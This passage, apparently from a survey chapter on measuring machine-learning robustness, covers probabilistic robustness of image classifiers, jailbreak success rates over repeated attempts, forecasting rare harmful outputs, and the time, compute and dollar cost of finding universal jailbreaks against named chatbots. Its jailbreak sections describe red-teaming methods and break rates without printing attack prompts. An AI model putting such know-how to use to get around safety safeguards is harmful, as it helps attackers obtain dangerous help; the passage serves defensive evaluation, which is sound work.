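With ρ = 0.01, an image passes if at least 99% of random perturbations leave the answer correct. Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training lowers accuracy so much because it makes a network handle a few rare perturbations, and that a network that doesn't have to handle them can do better on everything else.

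A network trained this way on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 8/255 on each pixel value, met the 1% tolerance on 88.55% of test images, compared with 82.32% for a network with standard adversarial training. Under a deliberate attack with the same limit on pixel changes, the first network classified only 0.71% of images correctly, while the adversarially trained one classified 47.07% correctly.

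*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first benchmark for probabilistic robustness, compared 13 training methods on 229 models and reversed the earlier ranking. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training met the 1% tolerance on 98.01% of images, compared with 92.56% for the method of Robey and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues conclude that probabilistic robustness generally comes "for free" with adversarial training, and they cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods.

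Much of this disagreement is about which images belong in the denominator. Zhang and colleagues count only images that the network gets right before anyone adds noise, and they consider it inconsistent that the 2022 results include others. Dividing the 2022 scores by each network's accuracy on unaltered images gives about 94% for the new method and 98% for adversarial training. This change alone reverses the ranking.

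Counting only the images the classifier labels correctly without noise isolates the effect of the noise. But someone who has to use the classifier in noisy conditions probably cares about how often it is right across all images. The table gives both figures for three CIFAR-10 networks of the same design from Zhang and colleagues. Each figure in the columns for all images is the accuracy on unaltered images multiplied by the share of those correct answers that stay correct under noise. This leaves out the few images that the classifier gets right only with noise.

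| Training | Correct, unaltered | Correct answers that survive noise of 0.03 | Correct under noise of 0.03, all images | Correct under noise of 0.1, all images | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 58.5% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 81.0% | 46.34% |

In weak noise, the ordinary network is right more often than the adversarially trained one, because it is 11 points more accurate without noise and loses little of that lead. In stronger noise, the adversarially trained network is right much more often. Adversarial training therefore makes correct answers more stable, but it makes the classifier more useful only when the noise is strong enough.

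### Which perturbations, and which inputs

Every probability in the table assumes uniform noise. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that testers rarely know the true noise distribution and that the usual choices, uniform or Gaussian, are only illustrations. They instead consider a set of distributions and report the lowest probabilistic robustness that any of them gives.

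Wang and colleagues searched for the worst distribution among mixtures of several Gaussians on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 16/255. One network kept 97.21% of its correct answers under uniform noise, 95.28% under Gaussian noise, 76.29% under the distribution the search found and 0% under AutoAttack. The researchers prove that the scores must come in this order. They also prove that the lowest score across a set of distributions equals robust accuracy if the set contains every possible distribution, because one of these puts all its probability on the single worst perturbation. A tester can therefore move the score gradually from the average case to the worst case by widening the set.

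The 76.29% is probably not the true minimum. Noise tailored to each image should be able to lower the score at least as much as noise chosen without regard to the image, as Wang and colleagues also prove. Yet in their comparison on this network, the untailored noise lowered the score to 73.25%, while the tailored noise lowered it only to 84.17%. The search must have failed to find worse distributions, so its results are upper bounds on the minimum, just as accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

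*Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks* (Scher, 2022) argues that no generic measure can capture real-world robustness, and that testers should model the likely perturbations separately for each application. Its method uses plain random sampling, so it is practical only for inputs made up of only a few values, which excludes photographs.

The inputs themselves also have a distribution. Reliability engineers call the pattern of inputs that a system meets in use its operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine it with local robustness to estimate the probability of misclassification per random input. In simplified form, the tester divides the possible inputs into regions and computes

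failure probability in use = sum over regions of (share of use in the region × failure probability in the region)

Suppose a car's camera system spends 90% of its time in daylight, 9% at dusk and 1% in fog, and misclassifies 0.1% of images in daylight, 1% at dusk and 20% in fog. Its failure probability in use is 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.2%, or 0.38%, and fog accounts for more than half of it. On a coast where fog takes up 10% of the time and daylight 81%, the same system has a failure probability of about 2.2%, almost six times as high. Dong and colleagues therefore treat reliability as a property that depends on the users as well as the software.

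Engineers can use this kind of number in the calculations they already make for safety-critical equipment. Zhao distinguishes systems that run continuously, such as flight control, from systems that act on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. The usual measure is failures per hour for the first type and the probability of failure per demand for the second. Safety standards set acceptable levels for such measures. Converting a classifier's failure probability into one of them is still difficult, because the rest of the system may catch an error or make it worse. Zhao describes the lack of a rigorous general method as an open problem.

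### Attackers and accidents

The main objection to all these measures is that an attacker does not choose perturbations at random. The ordinary network in the table above keeps 97.64% of its correct answers in random noise but none under attack, so the first figure is a badly misleading measure of its security.

Webb and colleagues accept this, and say that against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are. The failures may also occupy such a small region that splitting stops before reaching it. They may even have zero probability. For example, if a model failed only when two pixel values were exactly equal, continuous random noise would never produce the failure, but an attacker could easily produce it.

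Wang and colleagues reply that many hazards, such as sensor noise, vibration and changes in temperature, don't search for a model's weaknesses as an attacker would. For these hazards, a worst-case measure can overstate the risk, because it rates a network that fails on a trillionth of all perturbations the same as one that fails on half of them. The researchers add that some attackers are unsophisticated and do try random noise.

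The reply is convincing for systems that face only accidents, if the tester's distribution resembles the real one. Zhao reasonably links worst-case measures to security and probabilistic ones to safety, but many systems need both. A road-sign classifier, for example, has to cope with both dirt and vandalism. A low failure rate on dirty signs can't replace a test against vandalism, but it does give some evidence of how the classifier would perform, because failure rates in noise and adversarial distances are closely related.

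### From noise to distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a model whose decision boundary is flat. Suppose that the boundary lies at an L2 distance d from an image, and that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ shifts every pixel value. As with randomized smoothing, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and an error occurs when this part exceeds d. If the error rate is μ, then

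d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. This is the certified radius of randomized smoothing with 1 − μ in place of p. A flat boundary was the worst case there, and here it is the assumption.

If σ = 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and shifting each by about 0.1 typically produces a perturbation of length 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. A model that withstands 99% of random perturbations of that length therefore still has an adversarial example 24 times closer. Random noise is spread over 3,072 directions, so very little of it points toward the boundary, whereas an attacker uses only the direction that leads there. If the image had only three values, typical noise would have a length of 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error.

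The formula also implies that the distance grows slowly as errors in noise become rarer. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million increases the distance only from 0.23 to 0.48, and at one in a billion it is 0.60. To reach 0.5, the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, the error rate in this noise has to fall to about three in ten million.

Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicts the adversarial distances of neural networks quite well, even though their boundaries aren't flat. For each test image, they compared the noise level that caused a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error an attack could find. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lay close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network was the furthest from it, with larger adversarial distances than its performance in noise implied. They concluded that it is unsurprising that adversarial examples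 are so close to ordinary images, given how often the same networks fail in noise.

Individual images can still differ a lot from the prediction. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. Applying the formula to the poodle errors alone would therefore overestimate the panda's adversarial distance by a factor of ten.

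A model's error rate in Gaussian noise limits how far the typical noisy copy of an image can be from an error, whatever the shape of the model's decision boundary. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the error rate μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A flat boundary keeps errors as far from the typical noisy copy as a given error rate allows. The bound applies to the noisy copies and not to the original image, so it doesn't rule out a model that fails on 1% of noisy copies and has a large adversarial distance on clean images.

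High-dimensional geometry also explains why a tolerance of almost zero is much easier to satisfy than a tolerance of zero. Robey and colleagues analyse how much performance a linear classifier must lose to become robust when each of two classes of points follows a Gaussian distribution. If the classifier may fail on a fixed share ρ of perturbations, however small, the loss shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows, but the loss does not shrink if no failures are allowed. In this setting, a classifier with enough dimensions can therefore be robust to 99.9999% of perturbations with almost no loss of performance.

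### Attack success rate and the number of attempts

Chance affects chatbots in another way, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. The same jailbreak can fail nine times and work the tenth. Testers report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. These two rates can be very different.

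Let pᵢ be the probability that one attempt on request i succeeds. The success rate per attempt is the average of pᵢ over all requests. If attempts are independent, the success rate after k attempts on each request is

ASR(k) = average over requests of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

Suppose model A has a 1% chance of giving harmful help on each attempt at any request, while model B always gives it on 1% of requests and never on the rest. With one attempt per request, both models are expected to give harmful help on 1% of requests. With 100 independent attempts per request, A is expected to give it at least once on 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of requests, and with 500 attempts on over 99%, while B's rate stays at 1%.

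Limiting the number of attempts protects A but does nothing for B, whereas a developer who finds B's bad requests can block them. An attacker who wants one specific piece of information will eventually get it from A by repeating the request, but will probably never get it from B. If any harmful answer will do, an attacker who tries 100 different requests once each has a 63% chance of at least one success against either model. A score "after 100 attempts" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester says whether the attempts repeat one request or cover many.

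A and B are the two extremes. For any model with an average success rate of p on one attempt, the rate after k independent attempts lies between p, as for B, and 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, as for A. The same distinction applies to the image measures. If the failure rate in noise is 1%, both models have an average probabilistic robustness of 99%, but with a tolerance of 0.5%, no input passes for A and 99% of inputs pass for B.

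### Forecasting failures from small tests

A safety test typically uses hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular chatbot answers billions a day. If each query has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, a test with 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of finding one. Over a million queries, at least one harmful answer is practically certain.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures before they happen. For each test query, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This number is informative even when no harmful answer has appeared, because a developer can calculate the probability of a particular harmful text from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word.

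The chance of at least one failure over n queries, with one answer to each, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities often account for most of this risk, and a small test is unlikely to include the worst of them. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability grows in a regular way as the number of queries increases. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, the exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in queries. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10⁻², or 1%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10%. In practice, they apply a logarithmic transformation, fit a line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

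To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and gave them to several Claude models. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for telling a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, but less useful near the top of the scale, where the true value behind a 5% forecast could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous few.

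Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate but excludes other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of whether any query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

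The forecasts assume that future queries resemble the test queries, and attackers can again break that assumption. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers, and Jones and colleagues leave changes in the kind of query to later work. They also checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. The method gives good evidence about what happens when many people repeatedly ask similar things, but it can't predict the effect of a jailbreak that nobody has thought of yet.

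### Published break rates in late 2026

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often attacks succeed against current models in the company's safety tests. For attacks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, the headline measure is the "chance of a break within one attempt", which is listed for 54 models.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
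|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

On one attempt, Gemini 4 Neon is about four times as likely as GPT-6.2 Astra to comply with a request about chemical weapons, but this ranking could change if an attacker keeps trying. After 50 independent attempts on each request, Astra's failure rate could be anywhere from 1.4%, if it is more like model B, to 51%, if it is more like model A. Neon's could be anywhere from 5.7% to 95%, which overlaps with Astra's range. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than either upper limit, because the attempts would no longer be independent.

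Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models, and it counts every message from a participant as an attempt. In the November 2026 competition, break rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates may not be comparable with those in the table, which come from different tests.

Another set of competition results, covering 26 models, includes the number of participants as well as attempts. There were 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts (2.8%), but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) ever achieved one. If every attempt had the same independent 2.8% chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one break. The average participant made more than 1,200. Many of those who failed may have given up after a few attempts, but those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks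 each, so the chance of a break seems to depend heavily on who makes the attempt.

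## What an attack costs

A break rate counts every attempt equally, though one may take a few seconds of copying and pasting and another a week of skilled work. Other measures record the time, computation or money an attack takes.

### Ciphers and safes

Cryptographers have long rated ciphers by their work factor, the amount of computation needed to break them, assuming the attacker knows the design but not the key. DES, a US encryption standard from 1977, has 56-bit keys, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, keys to try. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same machine would need about 5 × 10²¹ times as long for a modern 128-bit key. An attacker could break either cipher by trying every key, so a yes-or-no definition of security would treat them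 alike.

Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates safes by how many minutes they resist a break-in. The door of a TL-15 safe withstood 15 minutes of attack with ordinary hand and power tools, counting only the time the tools were in use. TRTL-30 means 30 minutes against tools and cutting torches, and TXTL-60 means 60 minutes against tools, torches and explosives. Each rating applies to a particular set of tools. The ratings are useful to a shop owner because burglars are usually in a hurry, and a TL-15 safe should hold against ordinary tools if the police arrive within ten minutes.

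A cipher's designer can set the work factor by choosing the key length, as long as nobody finds a shortcut. A chatbot's safeguards have no comparable setting, so testers have to attack the model and record the resources they used, much as people who test safes do. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) recommend this approach for language models in *Risk Under Pressure*. In their example, one model complies with a harmful request immediately, while another complies only on the tenth attempt. After ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort.

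### Is cost the degree of security that matters?

The argument for measuring cost goes roughly as follows:

1. Attackers have finite means.
2. Attackers don't attempt a break that costs them more than it yields.
3. Therefore, the cost of a break is the degree of security that matters.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also think that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

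All attackers have limited resources, but some have far more than others. A lone extremist may have a few hundred dollars and some free evenings, while an intelligence service can pay a team for months. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, said in a 2026 podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that the best current safeguards can deter some attackers but are probably not enough against a nation state or a well-funded criminal gang.

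The premise about profit is weaker. It fits people who run scams or sell stolen data, because they can compare what they spend with what they earn, but terrorists aren't trying to make money and hobbyists break models for fun. Some attackers also underestimate the cost and attempt a break they wouldn't have tried with better information.

Cost still matters for attackers who don't care about profit, because they can't spend more than they have. A price of $14,000 would put off a fraudster who expects to make $5,000 and stop a terrorist with $2,000, but would do little against a terrorist group with $100,000. The number of attackers a safeguard stops therefore depends on their budgets. Suppose four determined attackers have $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $1 million. Raising the cost of a break from $58 to $278 stops one of them, but the much larger increase from $20,000 to $900,000 stops nobody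 else.

Gleave expects attackers to put in more work as models become more capable, because a successful break will be worth more to them. If the cost of breaking a model's safeguards stays at $10,000 while the model becomes capable of more dangerous things, the same safeguards will deter fewer people.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) points out that someone who gets a refusal from one model will probably try several others. If three models can give the same help and cost $100, $5,000 and $20,000 to break, a sensible attacker pays $100. Doubling the cost of breaking either of the other two would make that model more robust without making the public any safer.

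I think the cost of an attack is a good measure only of how well one system holds out against attackers with a given budget. The danger to the public also depends on who the attackers are, which other systems they can use and how much harm a successful attack lets them do.

### Hours of expert work

The simplest way to record the effort an attack takes is to measure a specialist's working time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts attack leading models to find universal jailbreaks, which are reusable jailbreaks that work on most harmful requests in a domain. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and over 7 hours in the later one, about 40 times as long.

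The two times cover different kinds of work. For the earlier model, the expert found and applied a public attack, so the 10 minutes exclude whatever time its inventors spent. For the later model, the expert had to develop a new attack. The comparison reflects the work real attackers would face, since they could also have used the public attack, but it doesn't show that inventing an attack became 40 times harder.

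Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and gives two more comparisons.

| Comparison | Faster break | Slower break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological requests | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological requests | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Recent models from two developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

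The model in the second row took 30 times as long to break for biological requests as for other harmful ones, so an average over all topics would describe neither case well. Davies attributes such gaps to how much developers invest in particular safeguards. More capable models aren't necessarily harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that a model's score on a test of general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

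Working time usefully includes skill, which a count of queries leaves out, but it depends heavily on the expert. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer, and an expert who has just broken one model starts on the next with better ideas. Davies adds that attackers have become more sophisticated each time defenders made progress, so a model that took seven hours to break in 2025 might take much less today, even if the model hasn't changed. The published comparison also gives only one time for each model, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference between models is luck.

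In 2026 Gleave said that FAR.AI's experts need weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the most robust models. This suggests that the time required has continued to rise, although FAR.AI and AISI may define success differently. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours.

### Computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues count arithmetic operations instead of hours. Their attacks make up to ten attempts on each harmful request. The count includes the operations needed to run the target model, any second model that helps the attacker, and the judge model that decides whether an answer is harmful. Running a model with N parameters (the numbers set in training) on L tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 2 × N × L operations. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore uses about 4 trillion operations to write a 250-token answer.

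A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded against the average number of operations spent per request. It resembles the robustness curve for images, but with the attacker's effort in place of the size of the perturbation. One useful summary is the compute to 50% risk, the average number of operations spent per request by the time the attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

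The researchers tested ten models on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and ran each test ten times. They used three existing attacks. One uses ready-made templates, one has a second language model revise the request, and one uses gradients calculated from the target model's internals. The table shows the compute needed to reach 50% risk for four of the models, in trillions of operations.

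| Model | Templates | Second model | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, after supervised training | 52.4 | not reached | not reached |
| Tulu 3, final version | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 | 31.3 | not reached |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 24.5 | 44.8 | 189.0 |

For the final version of Tulu 3, attacks with gradients cost almost 20 times as much as attacks with templates. An attacker who cares about cost would choose the cheapest attack, so the lowest figure in a row is the best estimate of the model's robustness. That figure is still an upper bound on the true cost, because somebody may invent a cheaper attack. "Not reached" means only that ten attempts weren't enough.

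Tulu 3 became easier to break during the later stages of its training. The cost of attacking it with templates fell by half. The other two attacks had not reached 50% success after supervised training, but they did against the final version.

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. This training raised the cost of attacks that use templates by 16% and of attacks that use a second model by 43%. But it made the model more vulnerable to the gradient attack, which succeeded within ten attempts on 67% of requests, compared with 36% for the original model. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used prompts in natural language, which didn't prepare the model for the unnatural text that the gradient attack produces. Whether the extra training made the model more robust depends on which attacks are available. The cost also varied by topic. With templates,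 breaking the safety-trained model cost about five times as much for harassment as for cybercrime.

Measuring robustness by counting operations favors larger models. Each attempt on a larger model takes more operations, so the model gets a higher score even if the attack succeeds after the same number of attempts. Under the gradient attack, reaching 50% risk took 20 times as much compute for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as for one with 0.5 billion. Part of that increase came from the extra compute needed to run the larger model, although the success rate after ten attempts also fell from 99% to 73%. With templates, reaching 50% risk took only 2.8 times as much compute.

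The totals also include the judge's computation, which a real attacker could avoid by reading the answers. By the researchers' formula and reported text lengths, judging an answer once should take about 32 trillion operations, more than some of the totals in the table. The ratios between attacks are probably more reliable than the absolute numbers.

All of these attacks cost very little money. The gradient attack, the most expensive, took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. If such a processor costs $1 an hour to rent, that is at most five cents per request, so a 20-fold difference in cost between attacks would not deter anyone. The difference could matter for much larger models, which Ehghaghi and colleagues leave to future work.

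### FAR.AI's dollar figures

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard expresses the cost of a break in dollars. The leaderboard is based on tests from July 2026, which Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Security Leaderboard*. The testers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 candidates. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester assembled the other 500.

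The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. The testers first tried every candidate on 8 requests in each domain. Candidates that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the domain's full set of 72. A candidate that worked on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

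| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $58 and $278 figures are the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The expert's choices made a large difference. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 1.8% of the random ones.

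An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of finding the first. They imagine an attacker who takes candidates in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If fewer than half succeed, the attacker drops the candidate. Otherwise the attacker continues to 103 requests to confirm that it is reliable. The expected cost is

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor

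The average number of requests per candidate is 8 + 95s, where s is the share of candidates that pass the first screen. The number of candidates tried is the size of the pool divided by the number expected to pass both tests. A candidate that passes the first screen gets 103 requests in total, a number that comes from a standard sample-size calculation. That is enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger one.

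Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, and that out of 1,000 candidates, 100 pass the screen and 20 pass both tests. The attacker then makes 17.5 attempts per candidate and tries 50 candidates, which costs $17.50. A redundancy factor of 1.5 would raise this to $26.25.

The redundancy factor is larger when the successful candidates share most of their building blocks. Timm and colleagues reason that ten variations of one trick amount to a single weakness. That reasonably describes how exposed a model is, since one fix might stop all ten. But an attacker who draws at random from the same pool is as likely to hit one of ten near-copies as one of ten distinct jailbreaks, so it isn't obvious that similarity should increase the effort needed to find the first.

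By this formula, Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 to break in four of the domains, and Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581. In biology, the testers found no universal jailbreak for either model. An attacker who skips the first screen would pay about 5 to 11 times as much. The ranking of the models stayed the same under all the settings Timm and colleagues tried, but the ranking of domains depends on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyberattacks as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but by the formula cyberattacks are the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke, at $206.

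### When the testers find nothing

Neither calculation works for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because both divide by the number of jailbreaks found, which was zero. A test with no successes still limits how common jailbreaks can be. By the same 3/n limit that applies to rare failures, if 1,000 random candidates all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all possible candidates are universal jailbreaks. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker would have to try about 333 candidates on average to find one.

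Timm and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their formula. They replace the zero with three successes, the largest expected number still compatible with finding none at 95% confidence, and get a cost of $14,200. They conclude that if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker who searches this way will probably have to spend at least that much, although an attacker could get lucky and find one early.

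This lower bound depends more on the size of the test than on the model. If the testers had tried ten times as many candidates and still found nothing, the bound would have been about $142,000 for the same model. The bound is also $14,200 wherever the testers found nothing, including in biology for Grok and Gemini, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Surprisingly, the bound is also the same whether or not the attacker uses the screen. A candidate that fails the screen takes 8 attempts instead of 103, so screening should save the most money on models where almost every candidate fails. If $14,200 is the right bound without the screen, the formula implies a bound of about $1,100 with it.

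The automated judge also affects the results. Compared with human labels, Timm and colleagues' judge missed 24% of the real successes overall and 33% in biology. At the biology rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. This may partly explain why Grok and Gemini appear so robust in biology, although the 33% comes from only 60 answers, and the same procedure found ten biological jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3. Missed successes probably don't explain the results for Claude and GPT, since humans checked 200 answers from earlier versions of these models and found no successes.

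### Known methods and the tester's tools

All of these measures cover only the attacks that somebody tried. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the target's answers, because they were too expensive to run on this scale. The work factors of ciphers have a similar limit, since they assume the best known method of attack, and cryptographers find them useful anyway. But cryptographers have studied the main ciphers for decades, whereas the models on the leaderboard were only weeks or months old.

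A successful attack gives an upper bound on the cost for anyone with the same tools, but a failed search gives a lower bound only for attackers who search in the same way. For example, Gleave estimates that an expert can break the leading models in weeks. If the work took two 40-hour weeks at $100 an hour, the labour would cost $8,000, well below the $14,200 that a random search is supposed to require.

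The figures also leave out the cost of building the tools. The $58 for Grok covers queries to the model, but not the work of collecting the building blocks and writing the software. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that for attackers without their tools, the figures are useful for comparing models but are not absolute prices. This reply is convincing when the gap between models is large and appears with both random and expert candidates, as it does here. It is less convincing when the gap is small, because a different attack can reverse the order, as happened with the two Qwen models.

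### The first break and later uses

The most serious objection is that the cost can collapse once somebody shares a break. A burglar who has drilled through one safe has to start again on the next, but a universal jailbreak works for anyone who has a copy. If finding it costs F and each use costs r, the average cost over n uses is

cost per use = F/n + r

If a jailbreak costs F = $14,200 to develop and r = 10 cents each time it is used, using it once costs $14,200.10, but using it 10,000 times costs an average of $1.52 per use. Someone who copies the jailbreak from a public forum pays only the 10 cents per use.

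Attacks can be very easy to reuse. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when they used the same short text with every request.

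Developers who run a model on their own computers can respond to an attack by fixing the weakness. Gleave compares jailbreaks to "zero-days", which are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. An attacker can use one quietly for a while, but heavy use attracts attention and leads to a fix. If a developer blocks the $14,200 jailbreak after 100 uses, the average cost per use is $142.10 instead of $1.52. The speed of the response affects the cost of misuse as much as the difficulty of the first break does. The cost stays low for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

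A measured cost can also go out of date quickly when developers fix weaknesses. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and Anthropic made the model available again on July 1 after addressing the problem. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks later and found no universal jailbreaks, but the same test might have had a different result in early June.

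Developers can also raise the cost of each use. They can ban accounts that send harmful requests, but Gleave says resellers make it easy to get a new account. He suggests requiring a deposit of, say, $500 for access to the latest models. If the developer bans an account after 50 harmful answers and the attacker loses the whole deposit, each answer costs an extra $10. The deposit makes misuse more expensive without making the model harder to jailbreak.

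Finding a jailbreak and using it can take very different amounts of effort, so an evaluation should report both amounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, has taken a step in this direction by proposing a system that grades a jailbreak by how easy it is to deploy, as well as by its scope and the capabilities it gives an attacker (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*).

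## Loss of accuracy under corruption and changed conditions

To measure robustness when there is no attacker, evaluators usually compare a model's accuracy in ordinary conditions with its accuracy in harder ones, such as fog. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it processes in use. Researchers create synthetic shifts by editing existing test images, and study natural shifts by collecting new, unedited images.

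### ImageNet-C and corruption error

The best-known test of synthetic shift is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of every photograph.

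Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of a reference model, the 2012 image classifier AlexNet. If E(c, s) is a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = sum of E(c, s) over the five severities ÷ the same sum for AlexNet

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

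The table shows the calculation for two corruptions, with errors averaged over the five severities. AlexNet and the later ResNet-50 are real networks, and the third model is invented.

| Model | Error, Gaussian noise | Error, changed brightness | Average error | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 88.6% | 56.5% | 72.6% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 70.9% | 32.2% | 51.5% | 68.5% |
| Invented model | 61% | 40% | 50.5% | 69.8% |

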